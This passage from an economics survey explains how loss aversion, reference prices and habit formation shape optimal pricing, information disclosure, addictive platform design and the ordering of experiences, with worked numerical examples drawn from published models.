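A sale can therefore make people expect to own the product, which raises what they will pay at other times, or expect a low price, which lowers it. Heidhues and Kőszegi's model includes both effects, but a buyer who plans to refuse the regular price does not feel that price as a loss. In Spiegler's model the reference price is what the shop charges, so a high price puts off even people who had no plan to buy. Which effect matters more probably varies between products, and neither paper measures it. Spiegler knew of only one attempt to test resentment of price increases in a real market, and it didn't support the idea.

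Prices can also be rigid when sellers compete. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008), in *Competition and Price Variation when Consumers Are Loss Averse*, study firms that sell similar products, such as CDs, to people who will certainly buy one of them. Suppose everyone expects to pay $15. With η = 1 and λ = 3, each dollar above $15 lowers a customer's utility by 4, while each dollar below raises it by only 2. A firm therefore loses customers about twice as fast when it raises its price as it gains them when it cuts its price, so for a range of costs, $15 is each firm's most profitable price. Firms with different costs can all charge the same price, so identical, unchanging prices don't prove collusion.

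In this market, loss aversion raises prices instead of lowering them. To switch to a cheaper rival, a customer has to accept a product she likes less, and she feels that loss more strongly than the gain from paying less. Firms therefore win fewer customers by undercutting each other. Spiegler points out that, according to Heidhues and Kőszegi, loss aversion also lowers prices in their model when it applies only to money.

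Loss aversion can also increase the price difference between unequal firms when some customers learn their tastes only after their reference points have formed. Heidhues and Kőszegi credit this finding to earlier work by Karle and Peitz, who also study such a market in *Competition under Consumer Loss Aversion* (2012).

### Controlling what buyers know

A seller can create attachment without changing the price, by deciding how much customers know about the product. In *Creating Attachment through Advertising*, Karle finds that loss-averse consumers will pay most when an advertisement describes only some of a product's attributes, so a monopolist does best to leave some out.

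Suppose, as an illustration, that a product is worth 150 to a third of customers, 100 to another third and nothing to the rest. They learn which group they belong to before they buy, but possibly not before they form expectations. Keep η = 1 and λ = 3, with no loss aversion about money. What the seller says in advance changes how much the middle group will pay:

| What the advertisement tells people | Most that the middle group will pay |
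|---|---|
| Exactly what the product is worth to them | 100 |
| Nothing | 133 |
| Only whether it is worth anything to them | 150 |

If the advertisement tells people everything, those in the middle group know the product is worth 100 to them and plan accordingly. If it tells them nothing, they have a one-third chance that the product is worth 150 to them, so they are already somewhat attached to it when they learn it is worth less. The third advertisement, which is entirely true, raises that chance to one half by removing the people who have no use for the product. The middle group will then pay 150, as much as people who value the product at 150 would pay if they had expected nothing.

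In *Advertising and attachment*, Karle and Schumacher (2017) analyse advertising that gives people verifiable information about how well a product suits them. They find that a monopolist's best strategy is to pool customers by sending the same message to people with different valuations.

*Selling in Advance to Loss Averse Consumers* considers tickets and unreleased products, which people often buy before they know whether they will want them. Informing consumers reduces the number who buy in advance without knowing their own tastes when sellers compete, but increases it when there is only one seller. Under monopoly, a rule requiring disclosure could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect.

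### When to break the news

Some optimisers control only when people learn about an outcome that is already fixed. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) studies a sender who knows whether the outcome is good or bad and wants the receiver to feel as well as possible while she finds out. Unlike the seller, the sender has no interests of its own.

Their answer differs from Kőszegi and Rabin's because they assume diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional bit of good or bad news matters less when more of it arrives together. Good news split across two days then pleases the receiver more than the same news delivered in one day. Without diminishing sensitivity, she is always best off learning everything at once.

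In one of Duraj and He's examples, the good outcome is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and both are equally likely. The receiver gets utility √x from news that raises her expected outcome by x, and −1.5√x from news that lowers it by x. The sender has five periods in which to inform her. If the outcome is good, the best schedule raises her confidence in it from 50% to 56%, 63%, 72%, 83% and finally 100%. If the outcome is bad, her confidence follows the same path until a randomly chosen period, when she learns that it is bad. By their formula, her expected utility from news is about 0.44 under this schedule and about −0.18 if she learns everything at once.

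The sender cannot announce bad news at the start and save good news for later. The receiver knows the schedule, so if she heard no bad news in the first period, she would conclude that the outcome was good, and there would be no good news left to give her. Her confidence can rise gradually only if she sometimes hears encouraging news when the outcome is bad.

Delivering bad news gradually is always worse than delivering it all at once, as long as losses weigh at least as much as gains. Duraj and He apply this to game shows. In one format, a contestant has to win all five rounds, with an 87% chance in each. In another, she needs only one win in five rounds, with a 13% chance in each. Her overall chance is one half either way, but viewers who want her to win get repeated good news in the first format and repeated disappointment in the second. Viewers who are not too loss-averse get more news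 utility from watching the first format than from looking up the result. With the second format, all viewers get more news utility from looking up the result.

Commitment matters here too, even though the sender is kind. Suppose the outcome is bad and the sender can choose what to say each day. Telling the truth at once gives the receiver −1.06. Raising her confidence to 56% and letting her discover the truth at the end gives about −0.88. The lie leaves her better off in total, so the sender is tempted to tell it, and a receiver who understands this will ignore encouraging messages. Duraj and He prove that if the receiver is not loss-averse, she can do no better than to learn everything on the last day. If she is sufficiently loss-averse, false hope would hurt her too much for the sender to want to give it, so she can believe good news again and can end up happier than someone less loss-averse.

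A seller may also control when people commit and when they learn the outcome. *Mechanism Design with News Utility* (Duraj, 2018) examines this choice for sales to a single buyer and for auctions. Suppose a bidder has an even chance of winning something worth 100, ignoring payments. If she bids and hears the result immediately, her expected gain–loss utility is 50. If she hears later, she first gains 50 as her hopes rise, and then either gains another 50 or suffers a loss of 50 that feels like 150. Her expected total is 50 + 25 − 75 = 0. In both of Duraj's settings, it is never best for the seller to have people sign up and bid at the same time and then wait for the result.

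When a seller faces one buyer, the best arrangement has no delays, provided that the buyer's loss aversion is the same for goods and money. In auctions, it can be profitable to make people sign up first, bid later and hear the result later still. By the time they bid, they have got used to the idea of paying, so the shock of it no longer lowers their bids. The bidders in Duraj's model foresee this before they sign up, so the organiser has to offer them better terms. Doing so can be worthwhile if losing money hurts them a lot and even the bidder who values the item least would clearly gain from entering. If bidders did not foresee the effect, they would not ask for better terms, and the delay would be more profitable.

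## Solving the model when a seller controls a habit

A seller can raise a buyer's expectations with a promise, but he can give her a habit only by getting her to use the product. Suppose a good costs nothing to make and is worth 10 to her in each of two periods. Once she has used it, going without it gives her a utility of −4. In the second period she will pay up to 14, because paying 14 leaves her with 10 − 14 = −4, the same as going without.

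A naive buyer doesn't foresee this. She pays 10 in the first period and 14 in the second, and ends at −4, while the seller earns 24. A sophisticated buyer knows that once she has used the good, she will be at −4 in the second period whether or not she buys again, so she pays at most 6 at the start. The seller then earns 6 + 14 = 20, the same as he would earn if the good created no habit. The extra 4 he earns from the naive buyer comes entirely from her failure to foresee the habit.

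Partial foresight gives a result in between. A buyer with projection bias θ, who foresees only a share 1 − θ of the change in her tastes, agrees to pay 6 + 4θ at first. The seller then gains 4θ from the habit, and the buyer loses 4θ.

If the buyer is sophisticated and the seller discounts the future, the habit costs the seller money, because he gives up 4 now to get 4 later. At β = 0.9, the present value of his earnings is 18.6 with the habit and 19 without it.

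Naivety can also keep a wasteful product on the market. Suppose each unit is worth 4 to the buyer and costs 5 to make. A naive buyer pays 4 for the first unit and 8 for the second, so the seller makes a profit of 2. A sophisticated buyer would take the first unit only if it were free, so the seller would lose 2 on her.

The analysis so far assumes that the habit only makes going without the good more painful. Suppose instead that going without causes no pain, but using the good in the first period raises its value to 14 in the second. The seller can then charge either buyer 10 and then 14, leaving both with zero surplus. But if he has to sell both periods together at one price agreed in advance, the sophisticated buyer will pay 24 and the naive one only 20, so the seller earns more from the buyer who foresees the habit.

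### Contracts signed before the habit forms

Mobile phone contracts often combine a monthly fee, an allowance of cheap units and a high price for anything beyond it. Triviza (2024) shows in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* that a seller would choose this pattern if his customers did not foresee their habits.

In the model, a customer signs a contract before she knows how much she will want the good. The contract sets a fixed fee, a price for the first unit she uses and a price for the second. She then has two chances to buy a unit, and each time she learns what a unit is worth to her that day. Using the first unit tends to make the next one more valuable to her, and it makes going without worse.

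The seller's best contract for a sophisticated customer is a two-part tariff, with a fixed fee and a price per unit equal to the cost of supplying it. She then buys a unit exactly when it is worth more to her than it costs to supply. This maximises the total gain, all of which the seller takes through the fee.

If the customer is even slightly naive, the seller does better by pricing the first unit below cost and the second above it, which Triviza calls "bargain then rip-off". For example, suppose a unit costs 50 to supply and, before any habit forms, is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer. A painful habit makes going without feel like a loss of 20, while a pleasant habit adds 20 to the value of the good. Either habit makes the customer willing to pay 20 more for the second unit, and a fully naive customer foresees neither, so the seller's best contract is the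 same in both cases. Triviza's conditions give a fee of about 26 and prices of about 45 for the first unit and about 65 for the second.

The high second price works because the customer underestimates how often she will pay it. When she signs, she thinks that after using one unit she will have a 35% chance of buying another at 65, but the true chance is 55%. She does foresee that using the cheap unit means facing a higher price next time, which makes her reluctant to start. The seller overcomes this reluctance by cutting the first price below cost. He can recover the discount through the fee, because she makes no mistake about the value of the first unit.

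Although the contract is the same, its effects on the customer are opposite:

| | Painful habit | Pleasant habit |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit from a naive customer | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Seller's profit from a sophisticated customer | 21.3 | 31.7 |
| Naive customer's average gain or loss | −5.1 | +4.1 |

A naive customer overvalues the contract when the habit is painful, and pays a fee that she would refuse if she understood it. When the habit is pleasant, she undervalues the contract, so the seller can't charge her for enjoyment she doesn't expect, but some naive customers will turn down a contract that would have been good for them. A seller's use of this pricing pattern therefore doesn't prove that he is exploiting anyone.

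So far the seller has known which customers are naive. For pleasant habits, Triviza also considers a seller who knows only what share of customers are naive. If he offered both of the contracts above, sophisticated customers would choose the one meant for naive customers, because its fee reflects what a naive customer thinks the service is worth, and a sophisticated customer knows it will be worth more. In the illustration, she would gain about 4.5 by switching.

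To stop the sophisticated customer from taking the naive contract, the seller cuts the fee on her own contract and leaves its unit prices at cost. He also makes the naive contract less attractive to her by raising both of its unit prices and lowering its fee. She minds higher unit prices more than a naive customer does, because she knows how much she will use. The naive contract still sells the first unit below cost and the second above it, because the seller can still exploit the naive customer's mistake. A naive customer doesn't want the sophisticated contract, because its fee is more than she thinks the service is worth.

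As a result, sophisticated customers benefit from the presence of naive ones, while naive customers lose from that of sophisticated ones. This proof does not cover painful habits. With the numbers above, if the habit is painful, the naive customer rather than the sophisticated one would want the other's contract, because it has the lower fee.

The pattern also persists under competition. Triviza finds that perfectly competitive firms set the same unit prices as a monopolist who can tell customers apart, and compete by lowering the fee. In the illustration, the fee would fall from about 26 to almost zero. Customers keep the money they save on the fee, but they still underestimate how often they will pay the high price.

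Phone contracts are weak evidence for the theory because other mistakes could explain them. Triviza cites models in which customers overestimate how well they can predict their own use, or lose track of how much they have used. Naivety may also depend on the contract. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) studies a monopolist whose menu of contracts affects how much effort customers put into thinking about their own behaviour, and so how many remain naive. A contract that costs naive customers a lot gives them more reason to think carefully before they sign. Those customers' preferences change between signing and consuming for reasons other than habit, but a seller of habit-forming goods might face the same constraint.

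### Promising not to exploit the habit

In the two-period illustration, the sophisticated buyer always bought one unit, so the seller lost nothing by charging 14 in the second period. Usually, though, a buyer who expects high prices later will buy less now. Nakamura and Steinsson (2011), in *Price Setting in Forward-Looking Customer Markets*, analyse a seller whose customers form a habit for his particular product. Their enjoyment depends on how much they consume beyond a share h of what they consumed last period. (The paper's symbol for h is γ.)

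Each extra unit a customer buys today therefore commits her to buying h more units tomorrow, h² the day after, and so on, if she wants to stay as satisfied as before. Leaving out discounting, the full price of a unit today is

p_t + h·p_{t+1} + h²·p_{t+2} + …

If h = 0.5 and she expects the price to stay at 10, the full price is 20. If she expects the price to rise to 12 tomorrow and stay there, the full price is 22, although today's price is still 10.

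She buys a share h of what she bought last period out of habit, almost regardless of the price, and a further amount that depends on the full price. Suppose this further amount has an elasticity ε of 5, meaning that it falls by about 5% for each 1% increase in the full price. The expected increase from 10 to 12 then cuts this further amount by 38% today.

Once customers have the habit, raising the price loses the seller few of the sales that come from it. Nakamura and Steinsson find that, if he cannot commit, his price is higher than the price he would have committed to by a proportion of roughly

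h / (ε − 1)

With h = 0.1, about the average in studies of household consumption, and ε = 5, this is 2.5%. Profit is lower than under commitment, and customers are worse off too. The formula is an approximation for weak habits. The model must assume that customers drop the product altogether if they get too little from it, because otherwise the seller would raise the price without limit.

Even a seller who can commit to future prices has a reason to exploit existing habits once. If his customers already have the habit when he commits, his best plan is to charge them a high price that day and promise never to do so again.

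Reputation can replace a binding promise. Suppose customers expect the lower price as long as the seller has always charged it, but expect the higher price forever if he ever charges more. A patient enough seller will then keep charging the lower price.

A simpler promise is to change the price only every other period. A seller who raises his price now would have to keep it next period, when his customers have had time to adjust, so he is less tempted to raise it. With the same numbers, the excess falls from 2.5% to about 1.3% if he is patient. But he can't respond when his costs or demand change. For a very patient seller, Nakamura and Steinsson's condition implies that the arrangement can last if the standard deviation of these changes is below about 4.3% of the price. In most models, by contrast, a rule against changing prices only hurts the seller.

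Customers usually can't see the seller's costs, so they can't tell a justified price increase from an opportunistic one. The best arrangement for the seller is then a price cap. He charges the cap when his costs or demand are high and less otherwise. The result is a rigid regular price with frequent sales, the same pattern that Heidhues and Kőszegi explain by attachment. Someone who sees this pattern in a shop therefore can't tell from it whether the seller is creating expectations or reassuring customers who fear future price rises.

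Some evidence suggests that sellers think this way. Nakamura and Steinsson cite a survey by Alan Blinder and colleagues in which 64.5% of firms reported having implicit contracts with their customers, and 79% of those firms called the contracts an important reason for keeping prices stable. But customers may dislike price increases for other reasons, including the resentment in Spiegler's model.

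A promise about later prices does not attract naive customers, such as the water users in Vietnam. The seller can attract them only with a low price now, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how patient he is.

### When building a habit pays

Suppose an action costs the seller c today and adds k to a customer's habit stock, the decaying total of her past consumption. The action might be a discount, a free sample or a feature that draws her back. Each unit of stock earns him κ in every later period, and the stock decays at rate δ. Next period the action returns kκ, the period after that kκ(1 − δ), and so on. Discounted to today, the returns are

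kκβ + kκ(1 − δ)β² + kκ(1 − δ)²β³ + … = kκβ / (1 − β(1 − δ))

The action pays if this exceeds c, which we can rearrange as

β > c / (kκ + c(1 − δ))

With the illustrative values k = 0.05, κ = 2, c = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the seller takes the action only if β exceeds 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87, and a myopic seller would never take it.

The habit's decay rate matters as much as the seller's patience. Even without discounting, the action returns only kκ/δ in total, which is 1 in this example. If δ were above 0.25, the total would be less than the cost of 0.4, and the action would not be worthwhile however patient the seller was.

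If a period is a month, a threshold of 0.87 is easy to meet. A seller with β = 0.99 a month, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year, values the returns at 0.91, more than twice the cost. But if a share of customers leaves each month and their habits then earn the seller nothing, the seller has to multiply β by the share who stay. With β = 0.99, the action stops being profitable once more than about 12% leave each month.

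The formula can also understate the return, because a customer with a larger habit may consume more, which partly replenishes her stock. If each unit of stock leads her to consume an extra 0.05 units, the stock shrinks by 5% a month instead of 10%, and the threshold for β falls to 0.83.

These calculations assume the customer does not ask for compensation. A sophisticated customer facing a painful habit would demand a lower price at the start, as in the two-period illustration, and the seller would have to include that discount in c.

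Foresight has a different effect when the habit is harmless. Boone and Shapiro (2006), in *Selling to Consumers with Endogenous Types*, study a monopolist whose customers value the product more after using it. The monopolist can't observe customers' willingness to pay or past purchases, so he must offer everyone the same menu of qualities and prices.

In one of the paper's examples, the seller sells to new customers at a loss. These customers value each unit of quality at between 1 and 2. Using the product can raise this towards 10, but only if its quality is at least 4. That quality costs 8 to supply, and the seller charges 4 so that even the least interested customers buy it. If use raises valuations quickly enough compared with the rate at which random shocks reset them, he recovers the loss from customers whose valuations have risen. In one such case, the paper's formulas imply that he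 sells to about 39% of customers at a loss but makes an average profit of about 3.8 per customer. If he sold only lower qualities, which do not raise anyone's valuation, he would make 0.67 per customer.

Boone and Shapiro prove that this seller earns more when his customers look ahead. He can't tell which customers have developed a taste for the product, so he can't charge them the full amount it is worth to them. Customers who foresee this will pay extra now for the chance to enjoy the product more later. The seller therefore gains by educating them, which Boone and Shapiro suggest is why makers of running shoes offer training diaries on their websites. A seller whose product creates a painful habit has the opposite incentive, because educated customers would demand a discount.

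### Platforms that earn attention

Many habit-forming services are free and earn money from advertising, so their revenue depends on how much time users spend on them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a platform that chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service gives the user less utility for any amount of time she spends on it, but makes each additional minute more valuable to her. She would therefore rather join a less addictive platform, but she spends more time on a more addictive one once she has joined it.

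They show that a habit can produce this combination. The user first decides whether to join, then spends time a₀ on the platform before she has any habit. Later, her enjoyment of spending time a depends on a − a₀d, where d is the platform's addictiveness. Her reference point is a₀d, so with a higher d she needs more time to get the same enjoyment. She foresees all of this when she decides whether to join, but her later self chooses how much time to spend and ignores the long run, so she can protect herself only by not joining.

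In the example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, a user who spends time a on a platform gets a benefit of 1 − e^{−(a−d)}, and each unit of time lowers her payoff by 0.5. The table shows the outcome for two limits on her total time.

| Total time available | Platforms | Addictiveness d | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

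When the user's time is scarce, a monopolist gains nothing by raising its addictiveness d, because she would give it all of her time even if it weren't addictive. With two platforms, each can take time from the other by becoming more addictive. Both do so, and neither ends up with more of her time. She is worse off than with one platform, even though she has two services to use.

When the user has more time, a monopolist raises d until she is barely willing to join. A rival limits how far each platform can raise d, because she can refuse to join one and spend her time on the other. If her time limit is 2 or more, the two platforms in this example no longer compete for the same time, so each behaves like a monopolist and her utility is zero.

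In the scarce-time result, the monopolist is indifferent between several levels of addictiveness, and Ichihashi and Kim make the artificial assumption that it picks the one the user likes best. They then drop this assumption by making addictive features costly to develop. If the cost is high enough, competition between a given number of platforms makes services more addictive however much time the user has. The platforms would then earn more if they all agreed to cap addictiveness, because they spend money taking time from one another.

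*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives another example of rivalry, in which a hypothetical Instagram faces competitors who switch to more addictive content. They become better at prolonging visits but worse at attracting new visits, and Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive in response.

A legal limit on total screen time can lead platforms to improve their services. In Ichihashi and Kim's example, cutting the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the user's utility from 0.07 to 0.11 with two platforms, and from 0 to 0.15 with one. A user cannot get this gain by limiting her own screen time, because a platform with many users will not redesign its service for one of them.

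A platform paid only by subscription has no reason to make its service addictive, because it doesn't earn more when the user stays longer. Ichihashi and Kim find that such platforms set addictiveness, d, to zero. The user isn't always better off, though, because she has to pay. Suppose there are two platforms, she has 1 unit of time, and spending it on them causes her no disutility. Her utility is 0.56 when the platforms compete for her attention and 0.48 when they charge subscriptions. The services are worse when they are addictive, but the time she would save by leaving one would be worth more to her on the other. Each platform therefore has to offer her a better deal to keep her.

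Competition protects the user in this model only because she foresees the habit when she joins. Research on phone use suggests that people often give such habits little thought. To extend the plotted example, suppose a naive user with 2 units of time joins a single platform expecting d to be zero. The platform can then raise d to 1.31, the level at which she spends all her time on it, and her utility falls to −0.5. She would not want to stop, because spending no time on the platform would then give her −2.7.

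## Solving the model when the order of prices or experiences is controlled

A shopper who has paid about $3 for a jar of peanut butter for months will notice when it costs $3.50. Marketing researchers call the price she has in mind a reference price, and they usually model it as an adaptive reference point, a weighted average of past prices. She only remembers what the seller has charged and does not work out what he will do next, unlike the buyer in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of sales. The seller therefore influences her reference price through the order of his prices.

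### The price a patient seller settles on

Suppose a seller with no production costs sells this many units in each period:

a − bp + g(r − p)

The first two terms are ordinary demand. The last term adds g sales for each dollar the price is below the reference price and subtracts g for each dollar it is above. As before, buyers keep a share α of their old reference price each period.

A higher price today also raises the reference price by 1 − α next period, by α(1 − α) the period after, and so on, which increases later sales. Once the price has settled, so that r = p, the seller has nothing to gain from a small change when

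a − 2bp − gp + gp · β(1 − α)/(1 − βα) = 0

The first three terms are the effect of a small price increase on today's revenue, and the last is its discounted effect on later revenue. Solving for p gives the steady-state price:

p = a / (2b + g(1 − β)/(1 − βα))

With a = 100, b = g = 1 and α = 0.5, a myopic seller ends up charging 33.3, and one with β = 0.9 ends up charging 45.8. Without the reference effect, both would charge 50.

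The myopic seller goes wrong because he judges a price cut only by that day's revenue. If buyers are used to paying 50, he cuts the price to 37.5 and his revenue rises from 2,500 to about 2,813, partly because buyers think they are getting a bargain. As they get used to lower prices, his revenue falls to 2,583, then to 2,444, and eventually settles at 2,222, even though he always charges the price that maximises that day's revenue.

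The patient seller avoids teaching buyers to expect low prices. At a price of 45.8, a slightly lower price would raise today's revenue at a rate of about 37.5 per dollar, but it would reduce the discounted value of later revenue at the same rate.

A longer memory lowers the steady-state price, because the cost of a discount then arrives later. *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2020) reports estimates of α from 0.47 to 0.925, depending on the product. As α rises over that range, the price in the illustration falls from 46.0 to 38.5. But β = 0.9 implies great impatience if a period is a week. At β = 0.998, equivalent to an interest rate of about 11% a year, the price is above 49 even when α = 0.925.

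*Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects* (Popescu and Wu, 2007) shows that the main conclusions hold for a very general class of demand functions. Managers who ignore the long-term effects of their prices systematically charge too little, and the steady-state price falls as the reference effect or customers' memory gets stronger.

Fibich, Gavious and Lowengart (2003), in *Explicit Solutions of Optimization Models and Differential Games*, applied a continuous-time version of the model to published estimates of the demand for peanut butter. If a 28-ounce jar costs the seller $2, a patient seller's best long-run price would be $3.25, compared with $3.30 if there were no reference effect. A myopic seller, who ignores how today's price affects later demand, would settle at $2.47 and, by these estimates, earn about 40% less profit in the long run than the patient seller. Shoppers were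 used to paying $2.57, so the patient seller would start at about $2.89 and take several months to approach $3.25. He would lose very little by charging a constant $3.22 from the start.

### Loss-averse buyers and a constant price

So far, a dollar above the reference price has mattered as much as a dollar below it. Suppose instead that buyers are loss-averse, with g = 1 for discounts and g = 2 for surcharges. With β = 0.9, the formula gives 45.8 for g = 1 and 42.3 for g = 2, and every price in between is now a steady state. For instance, if buyers are used to paying 44, the seller should keep charging 44.

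To see why, imagine buyers with g = 1.5 in both directions. The formula then gives exactly 44, so the seller cannot gain by moving away from 44. Compared with these buyers, loss-averse buyers respond less to a discount and more to a surcharge, so any move is even less attractive. Fibich and colleagues build their solution this way, by finding the symmetric case that matches the buyers' starting point.

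Two identical shops could therefore charge different prices forever because their customers started with different reference prices. If buyers start with a reference price above 45.8, the seller gradually lowers his price to 45.8, and buyers see a discount throughout the decline. If they start below 42.3, he gradually raises his price to 42.3, and they see a small surcharge throughout the rise. Popescu and Wu find the same pattern in their more general model and show that the range of steady states is wider when buyers are more loss-averse.

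This is nearly the opposite of what Heidhues and Kőszegi found, although their buyers are loss-averse too. Here buyers feel gains and losses only about the price, as in Spiegler's model, so a sale creates no attachment for the seller to exploit.

### Gain-seeking buyers and price cycles

If buyers respond more to discounts than to surcharges, the seller earns more by alternately raising and lowering the price. Suppose buyers remember only the last price (α = 0) and the seller alternates between 55 and 45. The table shows the seller's revenue in each period. A constant price of 50 would earn 2,500.

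| Buyers | Revenue at 55 | Revenue at 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse (g = 1 for discounts, 2 for surcharges) | 1,375 | 2,925 | 2,150 |
| Neutral (g = 1 for both) | 1,925 | 2,925 | 2,425 |
| Gain-seeking (g = 2 for discounts, 1 for surcharges) | 1,925 | 3,375 | 2,650 |

The high price reduces sales, but it makes the next price look like a bargain. Popescu and Wu show that when buyers are not loss-averse, the best policy is to cycle prices. Hu, Chen and Hu (2016) find that when demand responds more to gains than to losses, prices can follow more complex paths, even if the seller is myopic.

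Real markets probably contain both kinds of buyer, since Campos-Mercade and colleagues found large differences in people's attitudes to gains and losses. *Asymmetric Reference Price Effects and Dynamic Pricing Policies* finds that in such a mixed market, for reasonable parameter values, price cycles can be optimal even when the gain-seeking group is quite small. A seller who measured only the average customer might therefore choose a constant price when regular promotions would earn more.

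### What competition changes

Competition lowers prices, but in most of these models it does not affect whether they cycle. *Asymmetric Reference Price Effects and Dynamic Pricing Policies* finds that prices cycle when buyers are gain-seeking and stay constant when they are loss-averse, whether there is one firm, two or several. The exception is when a buyer's reference price is the current price of the brand she last bought. With gain-seeking buyers, a single retailer managing two brands would then still cycle their prices, but two competing brands would keep theirs constant.

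Fibich and colleagues find that competing firms also settle on a constant price when buyers are loss-averse. In the peanut butter example, their formula for firms that commit to their output in advance implies that a second identical firm would reduce the long-run price from $3.25 to about $2.82. Ordinary competition accounts for nearly all of the fall, and the reference effect lowers the price by only about 4 cents.

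Unlike these firms, which know how demand works, the two firms that Golrezaei and colleagues study know neither the demand function nor how the reference price forms. Buyers have a single reference price that depends on both firms' past prices. Each firm repeatedly adjusts its own price in the direction that would have raised its latest revenue, and prices converge if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

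Once prices settle, each firm's price maximises its current revenue, given its rival's price and the reference price. Neither firm accounts for the revenue it later loses by teaching buyers to expect lower prices, so trial and error leads both to myopic prices. The stability result may also depend on demand being linear, since *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand* (2023) points out that a crucial step in the proof requires it.

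### When buyers remember every price

Websites now track prices for shoppers, and Google labels some hotel rooms with messages such as "28% less than usual", based on the hotel's average price over the past year. Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, argue that tools like these give customers a much longer memory of prices. They model the reference price as the average of all prices so far, weighted equally.

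A constant price can then be a poor choice. Suppose buyers are again neutral, and the seller charges 60 for the first half of a long selling season and 50 for the second. He earns 2,400 per period in the first half, 100 less than he would have earned at 50. In the second half, the reference price falls only from 60 to 55, so 50 looks like a bargain throughout and he earns about 2,847 per period. Overall he earns 5% more than with a constant price of 50, however long the season is.

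If buyers forgot old prices at the rate α = 0.5, the same price cut would bring in an extra 1,000 in total, because they would soon get used to paying 50. Charging 60 for more than ten periods beforehand would cost more than the extra 1,000.

Agrawal and Tang prove that when every past price counts equally toward the reference price, never raising the price is optimal with gain-seeking buyers and close to optimal with loss-averse ones. How long buyers remember past prices can therefore matter as much as their loss aversion. A platform that chooses which past average to display partly controls both that memory and the reference price.

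### When buyers remember the best recent offer

Some buyers may remember the best recent deal instead of an average. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (*Personalized Promotions in Practice*, 2025) worked with a large American home-decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10–20% off. For 11 days, about 150,000 customers received coupons chosen at random from four values between 12% and 20%. People who had recently received a good offer were less likely to buy, and the best recent offer predicted purchases better than the average did.

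The size of the effect is uncertain. Among customers whose coupon that day was 12% or 15%, the purchase rate was 70% higher if they had seen nothing better than 15% in the previous five days. But only about one customer in 32 would have had five such days in a row by chance, and customers bought something on fewer than one day in a thousand, so the comparison is probably based on a few dozen purchases at most.

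Baek and colleagues then solve for the best sequence of offers. A good offer should appear only once at a time, but a worse one should follow it for as many days as customers remember. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer who spends $100 whenever she buys remembers the last three days, and that her chance of buying on a given day is:

| Best offer in the last three days | Offered 10% today | Offered 20% today |
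|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 2% |

Offering 10% every day earns the retailer $1.80 a day on average, and offering 20% every day earns $1.60. Three days at 10% followed by one day at 20% earns about $2.01. Alternating between the two offers earns only $1.48, because the customer always remembers a 20% coupon and is never impressed by the next one.

This policy has not had a comparable field test. The algorithm the retailer adopted maximises each day's revenue, and it raised revenue by 4.5% in a test on 20 million customers. It still varies people's coupons, because it predicts that someone who has just had a large discount will respond less to another. Since it replaced a system that sorted customers into rough groups, most of the gain may have come from better targeting.

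### The order of experiences

The organiser of a concert or a guided tour often has a fixed set of items and controls only their order. Suppose three items have qualities 1, 2 and 3. An attendee's reference point starts at 2 and then equals the quality of the previous item. Her enjoyment of an item rises by half of any gain relative to the reference point and falls by the whole of any loss.

| Session | First item | Second item | Third item | Total | Reference point afterwards |
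|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising order (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Falling order (3, 2, 1) | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Rising order again, after a rising session | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |

The rising order is better for a single session, but it leaves her with a high standard, so the next session starts with a large disappointment. Every session after the first has a value of 5 whether the organiser always uses the rising order or always uses the falling order, so the rising order's only advantage is the extra 1.5 in the first session.

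Alternating the two orders works better over a long relationship. A falling session after a rising one is worth 4, but it lowers her reference point to 1, so the next rising session is worth 7. The average of 5.5 is the highest any sequence of orders can sustain, because alternating avoids the drop from 3 to 1 between sessions. An organiser judged on each session separately would never choose the falling order, since after a rising session another rising one is worth 5 and a falling one 4. An organiser who counts later sessions should alternate if β is above one half. The same conflict can arise for a recommender that chooses what to show next.

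Many organisers care more about what customers remember than about how they feel at each moment. Das Gupta's dissertation, *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, maximises the total enjoyment that a customer remembers. *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016) combines acclimation, in which people get used to the current level of service, with gradual forgetting.

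Forgetting favours putting the best activity near the end, where people will remember it, and acclimation favours a steep improvement. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels conclude that a short experience should build steadily, with most of the time spent on the best activities. A long one should start well, dip in the middle and finish strongly, with most of the time spent on the weakest activities. The dip lowers the customer's standard, so the finish feels better.

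A simpler example shows how a drop in quality can help. Suppose four activities have qualities 1 to 4, and a customer's enjoyment of each is its quality plus twice the change in quality from the previous activity, with the first compared to zero. Her memory of every earlier activity fades by the same proportion each time a new one begins.

| Order | Enjoyment at the time | Remembered if 10% fades at each step | Remembered if 50% fades at each step |
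|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 18 | 15.7 | 10.6 |

When the same activities are spread over a longer visit, the customer forgets more between them. She forgets most of the disappointment in the middle but still remembers the jump at the end. Her total enjoyment during the visit is the same in both orders, so the organiser gains only from what she forgets. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, a later review of this research, adds satiation and again finds that the best sequence generally neither rises throughout nor falls throughout.

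### When the best option so far is the standard

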